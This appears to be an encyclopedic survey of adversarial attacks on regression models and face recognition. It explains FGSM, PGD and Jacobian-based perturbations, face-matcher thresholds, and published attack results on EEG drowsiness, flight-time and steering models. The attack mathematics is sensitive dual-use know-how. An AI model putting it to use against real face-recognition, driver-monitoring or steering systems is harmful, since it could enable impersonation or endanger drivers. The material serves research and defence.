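# Adversarial attacks on regression models and facial recognition systems

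## Regression, face recognition and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input or training data that makes the model produce a wrong output. In the best-known example, an attacker alters the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on spam filters to 2004 and effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. They count more than 11,000 preprints on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

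Most of the literature on adversarial attacks is about classification. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, as an email filter does when it marks a message as spam or not spam. A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as the likely sale price of a house given its floor area, age and location. Face recognition resembles both. Its network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the system then makes a yes-or-no decision about whether two such lists belong to the same person.

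### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input. If the input is a list of numbers $x$ (pixel values, sensor readings, the features of a house), the perturbation is a second list $\delta$ of the same length, and the model receives $x + \delta$. Without a limit on $\delta$, the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could replace a photo of a panda with one of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the largest perturbation they allow, and measure size with a norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. For a perturbation of (0.3, −0.4, 0), the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

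The choice of norm affects how an attack distributes its changes. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount, which produces a faint perturbation across the whole image. An L1 budget tends to favour large changes to a few features.

All of these norms stand in for human judgment. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, start from the requirement that a human observer should still give the right answer for the altered input. Nobody has a formula for that observer's judgment, so a bound on the norm replaces it. This substitution fails for some attacks. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that a small norm bound does not describe a visible patch stuck onto part of a picture, although a person may not find the patch suspicious. This matters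 for face recognition because an attacker can wear the perturbation.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack alters the training data, by inserting records, editing them or changing their labels, so that the resulting model is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the model. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for attacks whose bad data only make the model less accurate for everyone.

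Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute anything the developer could. Few real attackers have that access, but the main reason to study white-box attacks, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden, but the attacker may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final decision. Recent black-box methods for classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries.

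Another black-box method requires no queries. The attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect, then tries it on the hidden target. If it works there, the attack has transferred. In gray-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks, the attacker knows, for example, the target's architecture but not its parameters.

### Two gradient attacks

The simplest white-box attack came from an observation about linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes its output by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the output most by moving every feature by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down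 where it is negative. With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$, so tiny changes to each feature can have a large total effect when there are many features. For an image of 150,000 numbers and weights that average 0.01 in size, shifting each number by 0.007 in this way raises the output by 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its effects mostly cancel.

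This argument applies to linear regression without modification, because it concerns changes in a continuous sum and does not depend on class labels.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

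Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input feature. While training adjusts the parameters, FGSM keeps them fixed and changes the input, which takes one backward pass through the network. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

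An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer $t$ can use the variant in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, so that the step lowers the loss for $t$. Both versions must produce a valid input. For 8-bit images, this means clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

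Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a change that leaves the digits readable to people, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Photographs need a much smaller change. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave an example image.

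"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a larger maxout network trained on clean and perturbed digits together, a defence known as adversarial training. The network's error on FGSM inputs fell to 17.9%. Perturbations still transferred between the two networks. Those built on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the original, and those built on the original produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. The 19.6% is slightly higher than the 17.9% from attacking that network directly, which suggests that a single gradient step missed some of the worst perturbations within the budget.

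Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches harder. It takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the input back whenever a step takes it outside. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers often run the attack from several random starting points within the budget and keep the best result.

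In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from classifiers of small images, and they acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

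The same work gave the field its usual yardstick, adversarial risk, which is a model's expected error when every input is altered in the worst way the budget allows:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Attacking a model means solving the maximisation inside the brackets, and adversarial training means choosing $\theta$ to make the whole expression small. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the inner attack to train a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Accuracy was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Regression models also have an adversarial risk, with a loss such as squared error.

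Since these methods need little more than a loss and its gradient, researchers soon applied them to other tasks. Balda and colleagues list much of the early work. In 2016 Tabacof and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. In 2017 Metzen and colleagues attacked image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and Xie and colleagues attacked object detection. The same year Cissé and colleagues attacked speech recognition with a method called Houdini, and Lin and colleagues attacked reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Some of these targets are harder to attack than a classifier. An object detector, for example, proposes many boxes of different sizes around the same object, and the attacker has to defeat all of them. Others proved almost completely vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues describe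 an attack by Carlini and Wagner that makes a speech recognition system transcribe a recording as any text the attacker chooses, although the recording sounds nearly unchanged. Balda and colleagues attacked autoencoders and a network that colours black-and-white pictures. They treated both as regression, which they described in 2018 as not yet widely explored.

### How a face recognition system decides

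*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the stages by which a face recognition system processes a photograph. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of one well-known model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting. A neural network then converts the prepared image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people.

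To compare two faces the system compares their embeddings, most often by cosine similarity, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, also use as a measure of attack strength. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it is above the match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. NIST describes the threshold, which is separate from the neural network, as a policy choice by the system's owner. A bank and a photo album app could therefore run the same model but decide differently about the same pair of pictures.

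Verification compares one face with another, as when a phone checks its owner or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches a gallery of many stored photographs or embeddings for a match to one face. The gallery in NIST's largest identification test holds 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that took part.

An attacker may want to lower a score or raise one. Dodging alters a face so that it no longer matches its owner, and impersonation alters it so that it matches a chosen other person. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and some papers call it "evasion", which is also the general term for any attack on a trained model. The attacker can alter the face in front of the camera, with printed glasses or a sticker, or alter the digital image after capture.

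A face recognition system makes two kinds of error even without an attacker. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes both as functions of the threshold, because raising the threshold lowers the first rate and increases the second. The equal error rate is their shared value at the threshold where they are equal, and it gives a single number for comparing systems. An early draft of US authentication guidelines specified an equal error rate of 1 in 1,000 or better, according to Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines*. Operators who worry mainly about impostors usually fix a low false match rate first and accept the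 resulting false non-match rate.

NIST reports its verification results in that form. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of the results as of October 2026, covers several kinds of photograph. When the test compared visa photographs with pictures from border crossings, at a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithm missed 0.14% of genuine matches and the median algorithm missed 0.78%. Image quality affects these error rates considerably. When the test compared border pictures with pictures from unattended kiosks, the best algorithm missed 3.34% and the median 13.17%, even at a looser false match rate of one in 100,000.

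At the same threshold, identification produces more false matches per search than verification because it compares a face with a whole gallery. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million strangers would return about 12 false matches on average. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore uses separate error rates for identification, expressed as functions of both gallery size and threshold.

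None of these figures measures resistance to attack. A false match rate of one in a million describes how often ordinary pictures of two different people score high enough to match. An impersonator searches for a picture that scores high instead of choosing one at random, and the rate does not limit how often that search succeeds.

### Boundaries, thresholds and plain numbers

A small perturbation affects the three kinds of model differently. A digit classifier might score an image 0.90 for "7" and 0.08 for "1". Even a large shift, to 0.70 and 0.25, leaves the label at "7", because the label changes only when another class takes the lead. Balda and colleagues quantify this protection using the margin, which is the top class's lead over its nearest rival. If the model is roughly linear around the input, no L-infinity perturbation smaller than the margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's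 gradient can change the label, so a classifier with wide margins and shallow gradients is hard to attack.

A face matcher also has a margin, the distance between the similarity score and the match threshold, but its owner can move the threshold. Suppose two photographs of one woman score 0.62, a photograph of a stranger scores 0.05 against her, and the threshold is 0.40. To dodge a match, she must lower the score by 0.22. To impersonate her, the stranger must raise it by 0.35. If the owner moves the threshold to 0.50, impersonation becomes harder because it requires an increase of 0.45, while dodging becomes easier because it requires a decrease of only 0.12. Moving the threshold doesn't change the network or how a perturbation affects the score. Success rates from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless both state their thresholds.

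Regression models have no decision boundary like the one between a classifier's labels. As Balda and colleagues put it, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks". Wherever the gradient is not zero, even a very small perturbation can change the output. If the model has several outputs, the attacker can use the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, to find the most damaging direction. But the change may be too small to matter, as when a perturbation raises a house valuation from $300,000 to $300,400. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but an experimenter who attacks a regression model has to decide how large an error counts as success, in dollars, degrees of steering or whatever unit the model predicts.

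## How an input is altered to shift a regression output

To spoil a regression model's prediction, an attacker has to find the small change to the input that moves the output furthest. Balda and colleagues turn this search into a linear algebra problem.

### From squared error to the Jacobian

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $y$ the correct answer, which may be one number or a list of them. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that makes the squared error as large as possible:

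$$\max_{\delta}\ \|y - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the chosen norm (1, 2 or infinity). For a neural network this problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute quickly, because $f$ is nonlinear and the error can have many separate peaks. Over short distances, however, the network is nearly linear, and its Jacobian $J$ predicts how the output will move: $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$. Each row of $J$ belongs to one output and each column to one input. Putting this approximation into the squared error gives

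$$\|y - f(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; 2\,(f(x)-y)^{T} J\delta \;+\; \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

The first term is the model's error without an attack, and $\delta$ does not affect it. The middle term grows when the perturbation pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error. The last term is the square of the shift in the output.

Usually the attacker doesn't know $y$. If a network adds colour to an old black-and-white photograph, for instance, there may be no colour original to compare the result with. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the model is fairly accurate and use its prediction $f(x)$ in place of $y$. This removes the middle term, so the attacker only has to maximise $\|J\delta\|_2$. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), by the same three researchers, had already formulated the attack as maximising the change in the model's own output.

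### The best perturbation under each norm

Under an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that shifts the output most lies along the top singular direction of $J$, the input direction that the matrix stretches most. This perturbation is the eigenvector of $J^TJ$ with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, and it shifts the output by $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of $J$.

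The problem is even easier with an L1 budget. The attacker computes the length of each column of $J$, picks the longest, and applies the whole budget to that one input. For a greyscale image, this changes a single pixel. Colour images need an extra constraint because each pixel consists of three numbers.

Under an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each one. But $n$ inputs allow $2^n$ combinations of signs, and finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as $n$ grows. Semidefinite programming, a standard approximation, takes time proportional to $n^6$, which is far too slow for images.

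Balda and colleagues use a greedy rule instead. They sort the columns of $J$ from longest to shortest and give the first a plus sign. Each later column gets whichever sign makes it point roughly the same way as the sum so far. The rule is fast, but it doesn't always find the best combination of signs.

The difficulty arises only when the model has several outputs, because a change that pushes one output further may move another back toward its original value. With a single output, $J$ is one row of numbers, and the attacker only has to change each input value according to the sign of its entry, as in FGSM.

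To illustrate the three solutions, suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs, its Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the budget is 0.1.

- Under L1, the columns have lengths 3 and 1, so the attacker moves the first input by 0.1. The outputs move by (0.3, 0), a distance of 0.3.
- Under L2, the largest singular value is 3 and its direction is again the first input. The distance is also 0.3.
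- Under L-infinity, the attacker can move both inputs by 0.1. The outputs move by (0.3, 0.1), a distance of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.01} \approx 0.316$.

The signs make no difference here, because each input affects a different output. They matter when several inputs affect the same output. Suppose three inputs have columns (6, 0), (1, 5) and (3, −4). The greedy rule gives the first two columns plus signs, for a sum of (7, 5), and then gives the third a plus sign too. With a budget of 0.1, the outputs move by (1.0, 0.1), a distance of about 1.00. Changing only the second column's sign to minus would move them by (0.8, −0.9), a distance of about 1.20.

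### Why the gradient vanishes

These solutions require the whole Jacobian, and for large images it doesn't fit in memory. For a network that turns one 680 × 480 colour image into another, $J$ has about 960 billion entries. Attackers of image models therefore prefer the gradient of the loss, which one backward pass delivers without ever storing $J$. At $\delta = 0$ that gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta L = 2J^T\,(f(x) - y)$$

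If $f(x)$ replaces $y$ in the loss, the gradient at the original input is zero. The loss then measures how far the model's output has moved from $f(x)$, and that distance is at its minimum, zero, before the input changes. Unmodified FGSM would therefore return the original input.

Balda and colleagues fix this by computing the gradient at a random point a short distance from $x$. In the two-input example, the loss is approximately $9\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$ and its gradient is $(18\delta_1, 2\delta_2)$. At the random point (0.01, 0.02), the gradient is (0.18, 0.04). The random point lies mostly along the second input, but the gradient points mostly along the first, which has a larger effect on the output. An L2 step of length 0.1 in the gradient's direction moves the output by about 0.294, close to the maximum of 0.3.

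The repair works because the gradient at a nearby point $\tilde\delta$ is approximately $2J^TJ\tilde\delta$. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $J^TJ$ and rescaling it is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's top eigenvector. In the example, each multiplication strengthens the first input ninefold relative to the second. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a method for making classifiers smoother around their training examples, has the same zero-gradient problem and solves it the same way. A single multiplication was enough for good results on its benchmarks. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used Boyd's generalised power method to handle other norms, including L-infinity. They worked with the hidden layers of image classifiers, where one Jacobian would have taken up about 30 terabytes, so they computed only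 its products with vectors.

Adding noise to the value that stands in for the true answer also works. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attack a model that forecasts electricity prices. They treat the model's forecast plus a little random noise as the true price, which makes the first gradient nonzero. They then change the input in ten small steps, each based on the sign of the gradient.

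If $\delta$ maximises $\|J\delta\|$, so does $-\delta$, and the linear approximation gives no basis for choosing between them. The real model is curved, so one of the two usually shifts the output more. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) recommends trying both and keeping the one with the larger effect.

### Autoencoders and image colourisation

Balda and colleagues tested their attacks on three networks. Two were autoencoders, one for MNIST digits with a compression rate of 96% and one for CIFAR-10 photographs with a rate of 50%. The third added colour to greyscale photographs from STL-10. They measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, averaged over 20 randomly chosen images. A drop of 10 decibels in PSNR means a tenfold increase in squared error. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same size.

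The digit autoencoder removed random noise from its inputs but failed to remove an L-infinity perturbation built with the greedy rule. On the same network, the one-step Jacobian attack was competitive with attacks that took many steps. On the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, changing a single pixel had little effect, but changing 100 chosen pixels, just under a tenth of the image, distorted the output far more than changing 100 random pixels did. The colourisation network was the most fragile. It produced badly wrong colours for images that looked nearly identical to the originals, and recomputing the gradient over several steps lowered the PSNR by more than 10 decibels.

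Balda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are somewhat robust, more so than classifiers, while other regression networks may not be. They tested 20 images per network and did not try to match the networks for size or training, so their comparison supports the claim about other regression networks better than the claim about autoencoders. More recent work also gives a reason to doubt that autoencoders are robust. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary attacks on some autoencoders fail because the gradient shrinks almost to zero as it passes back through layers whose weight matrices have singular values near zero. The attacker then has almost no gradient to follow, even though damaging perturbations exist.

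Their attack, GRILL, multiplies the distortion of the final output by the summed distortions of the intermediate layers. When the gradient of the output distortion fades, the intermediate layers still supply a usable direction for changing the input. On an autoencoder called DiffAE, GRILL produced 14% to 16% more output distortion than the strongest existing attack. On another, NVAE, the advantage reached 102% when a defence was running and both attacks accounted for it. On two autoencoders without such extreme layers, GRILL did about as well as the older attacks when no defence was running. It is unknown whether fading gradients affected Balda and colleagues' small autoencoders, but the failure of a weak attack does not by itself show that a network is robust.

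### Shifting the output by a chosen amount

The attacks described so far push the output as far as possible in any direction, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack on classifiers finds the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adapts this attack to regression models used in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). These interfaces take as input electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One possible use is a monitor that estimates a driver's drowsiness and suggests a break, so an attacker who lowered the estimate could keep an exhausted driver on the road.

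Since there is no label to aim for, Meng and colleagues choose a distance $t$ and look for the smallest perturbation that raises the model's output $g$ by at least that much. Their attack, called CW-R, minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2 + c \cdot \max\{\,g(x) + t - g(x'),\ 0\,\}$$

where $x'$ is the altered input. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty for falling short of the target, and it drops to zero once the output has risen by $t$, so the attacker gains nothing by going further. At the start the penalty is exactly $t$ and its slope is that of the model itself. The zero gradient that hampers the untargeted attack therefore doesn't arise in the penalty, even though $g(x)$ takes the place of the true value here too.

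The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms. If it is too small, the attack tends to leave the input unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack changes the input more than it needs to. CW-R chooses $c$ by binary search over nine rounds, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. To keep every input value between 0 and 1, CW-R sets $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh\omega + 1)$ and searches over $\omega$, which can take any value.

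Meng and colleagues also built IFGSM-R, an attack that needs less computation. It keeps only the penalty term and reduces it in small, clipped steps, as PGD does.

Meng and colleagues tried both on two sets of recordings. The first came from a simulated driving task, with usable data from 15 people and about 1,000 samples each, and the models estimated drowsiness. The second came from 17 people who responded to a visual signal, and the models estimated their reaction time. The models were a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained some models of each kind on data from the person being tested and others on data from everyone else.

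With $t = 0.2$, both attacks succeeded on close to 100% of inputs. For the neural network trained and tested on the same driver, the mean drowsiness estimate was 0.372 before the attack. CW-R raised it to 0.572 with a mean L2 perturbation of 0.59, while IFGSM-R overshot to 0.617 with a perturbation of 1.73. Random noise of size 1.87 left the mean at 0.372 and never produced the required shift. When plotted, the original and altered signals almost completely overlapped. Perturbations built on the neural network also raised the outputs of the ridge regression, and vice versa, though by less than on the model they were built for. The transfer experiment covered only the reaction-time data with models trained on the same person.

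A shift of 0.2 is about as large as these models' ordinary errors. Without an attack, their root-mean-square error was 0.13 to 0.18 on a person they had trained on and 0.21 to 0.24 on a new person. The attack is still worse than ordinary error because it moves nearly every estimate in the direction the attacker wants. Meng and colleagues tested only upward shifts, but their method applies equally to downward ones, which the drowsy-driver scenario requires.

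### The Jacobian attack on tabular data

Brain signals and images have many inputs of the same kind, but much industrial regression uses tables, where one column might hold a distance in kilometres and the next a departure delay in minutes. A single limit on the size of the change makes little sense for both. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) extended the Jacobian attack to such data in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*.

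The budget weights each feature, typically by its standard deviation, so features that normally vary widely may change more. The weights can also account for correlations between features. *SHERLOC* (2026) uses a similar weighted budget to attack linear models. For those models, the Jacobian is the model's weight matrix, and the approximation is exact if the attacker has estimated that matrix correctly.

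Gupta and colleagues also let the attacker choose how to measure damage to the output, and this choice can make the L-infinity problem easy. If only the largest change to any single output counts, the attacker finds the row of the weighted Jacobian with the largest sum of absolute values and gives each input change the sign of the matching entry, without searching over sign combinations. In the earlier two-output example, this attack moves the first output by 0.3.

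Solving the linear problem gives a few candidate perturbations, such as $\delta$ and $-\delta$. The attack tests each on the real network and keeps the one that moves the output furthest from the true value, or from the model's original prediction if the true value is unknown. In the L2 case, refining the result with projected gradient steps improved it only marginally.

The attack can also leave some inputs unchanged, such as categorical inputs like an airline's name, where any change would be easy to notice. The attacker has to exclude these inputs before solving for the best changes to the others. Suppose a model has one output, with slopes of 3 and 4 for its two inputs, and the L2 budget is 0.1. The best attack on both inputs is (0.06, 0.08). Deleting the second change afterwards leaves a shift of only 0.18. An attack designed for the first input alone uses the whole budget on that input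 and shifts the output by 0.3.

Gupta and colleagues compared their attack with random noise on three public data sets and one industrial data set. The industrial set has about 740,000 test cases, and the network tested on it refines the estimated arrival time of a flight. The table gives the mean absolute error under L2 budgets, with every input scaled to unit variance. Units differ from row to row.

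| Prediction task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Jacobian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0068–0.0069 | 0.0142 |
| Red wine quality | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.66 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0107 | 0.0325 |

The Jacobian attack more than tripled the error on flight arrivals, while random noise of the same size raised it by about a sixth. The wine and abalone models were much less accurate to begin with, and their errors grew by about 40%. Random noise sometimes brought a prediction closer to the truth, which the attack avoided.

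Leaving the categorical inputs unchanged made almost no difference for flights and abalone. On the wine data, the average shift in the output rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.13 at a budget of 0.1, when Gupta and colleagues attacked only 8 of the 11 inputs. An attacker who can change more inputs should never do worse, so the linear approximation probably missed some stronger perturbations. The figures in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on the shift possible within the budget.

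### What counts as success

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that adversarial attacks on regression have no formal definition. It instead uses the perturbation within the budget that causes the largest deviation in the output. Under that definition, every input has an adversarial example, even if it is harmless, and experiments measure average error instead of a success rate.

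Other researchers set a minimum deviation, such as Meng and colleagues' $t$, and count the attacks that reach it. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) and *UniAda* (2026), which both attack steering models, also use such a threshold, and *UniAda* describes it as normal practice. The threshold can also come from the application. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Deng and others on driving models, in which the threshold represents an acceptable range of error.

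An attack's average shift and its success rate can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose one attack shifts each of ten house valuations by $30,000, while another shifts one valuation by $300,000 and leaves the rest alone. The average shift is $30,000 in both cases. If a shift of at least $25,000 counts as success, the first attack succeeds on all ten houses and the second on only one. If the threshold is $50,000, the first attack never succeeds and the second still succeeds on one house. A success rate at a single threshold gives little information unless the threshold corresponds to a real consequence.

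An attack's measured success also depends on whether the shift is measured from the true value or from the model's original prediction. Meng and colleagues state their goal as a distance from the true value but count successes by distance from the original prediction. If a driver's true drowsiness is 0.5 and the model estimates 0.3, an attack that raises the estimate to 0.5 counts as a success, even though it corrects the model's error. Such cases were not typical, since the overall error rose in every condition they tested. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both distances. They also report a relative measure that compares the error before and after the attack on a scale from 0 to 2, leaving out cases in which the error fell. For flight arrivals at a budget of 0.2, this measure averaged 1.24. For a single prediction, that value would mean the error had grown to about four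 times its original size.

Kortmann and Cramer attack price forecasts that a factory uses to schedule production for the cheapest hours of the day, and they measure success by how much money the factory loses. They found that the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. A forecast that is too high by the same amount at every hour has a large error, but the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, so a factory with a fixed daily output would keep its schedule. They therefore also run a targeted attack towards a forecast reflected around the day's average price, with the peaks and troughs exaggerated threefold, so that expensive hours look cheap.

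### Whether the true answer changes too

Measures that compare the attacked output with a true value assume that the perturbation does not change that value. This is usually a safe assumption for a classifier, because a panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda. In regression, however, the correct output normally varies with the input. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, make this assumption in their experiments but admit in a footnote that it is "not absolutely true". They keep it because nobody knows the function that generates the true values.

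Nguyen and Raff argue that if that function were known, the change in the model's output should be compared with the change in the true value. Suppose a house gains 50 square feet and its real value rises by $10,000. A model that raises its valuation by $10,000 has behaved correctly, one that raises it by $40,000 has overreacted by $30,000, and one that doesn't change it has underreacted by $10,000. Because the function is unknown, they estimate a reasonable amount of change from the training data by measuring how much each example's answer differs from its nearest neighbour's.

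How much of the shift in a regression output is error depends on what the attacker alters. Falsifying the recorded floor area of a house doesn't change the house's value, so the whole shift in the valuation is error. The same is true of tampering with a driver's EEG signal on its way to the computer, because the driver is no less tired. If the house really has been enlarged, part of the shift is legitimate.

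The effect of an attack on an autoencoder is harder to measure because the correct output is the input itself. A perfect autoencoder would copy the perturbation along with the picture, so its output would move by exactly $\delta$. Comparing that output with the original picture would show an error even though the network had worked correctly. The comparison with random noise in Balda and colleagues' experiments helps because a perfect autoencoder would have the same squared error for random and adversarial perturbations of equal L2 length, so the extra error from the adversarial ones must come from the network.

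## Attacks on steering, imaging, wireless and forecasting models

Researchers have attacked regression models that steer cars, reconstruct medical scans, predict the loss of a radio signal and forecast the weather. They ran all of these attacks on a computer by altering images, measurements or records, and none involved a moving car, a patient in a scanner or a live network. In most of the attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

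### Steering angles

A steering model predicts a steering-wheel angle from a front-facing camera image. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) describes an early attack on two such models from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. The experiments tested each model in two forms, one that predicted the angle and one that only chose between left, right and straight. Its authors knew of no earlier evasion attack on regression by a convolutional network, the usual kind of image network.

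*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared five attacks on three steering models. The models were Epoch, from the Udacity competition; DAVE-2, from Nvidia; and VGG16, an image classifier with a new output layer. The test data were 5,614 frames from real roads, with steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. Without an attack, the models' root-mean-square error was between 0.091 and 0.106, compared with 0.207 for always predicting straight ahead. An attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3, about three times the ordinary error.

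The first attack, IT-FGSM, repeats a targeted version of FGSM five times. Opt searches for a small perturbation that moves the steering angle by a chosen amount, and AdvGAN trains a second network to produce such perturbations. Opt and AdvGAN also have universal versions, which apply one perturbation to every frame. The table gives the white-box success rates.

| Model | IT-FGSM | Opt | AdvGAN | Opt, universal | AdvGAN, universal |
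|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| DAVE-2 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| VGG16 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

These rates are not a fair comparison of the methods because their perturbation budgets differed. IT-FGSM used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.05 in total, even if every step used the full amount. AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3, and Opt penalised large perturbations without a fixed limit. In one example, Epoch predicted −0.04 for the original frame, 0.03 after IT-FGSM and 0.67 after the universal version of Opt.

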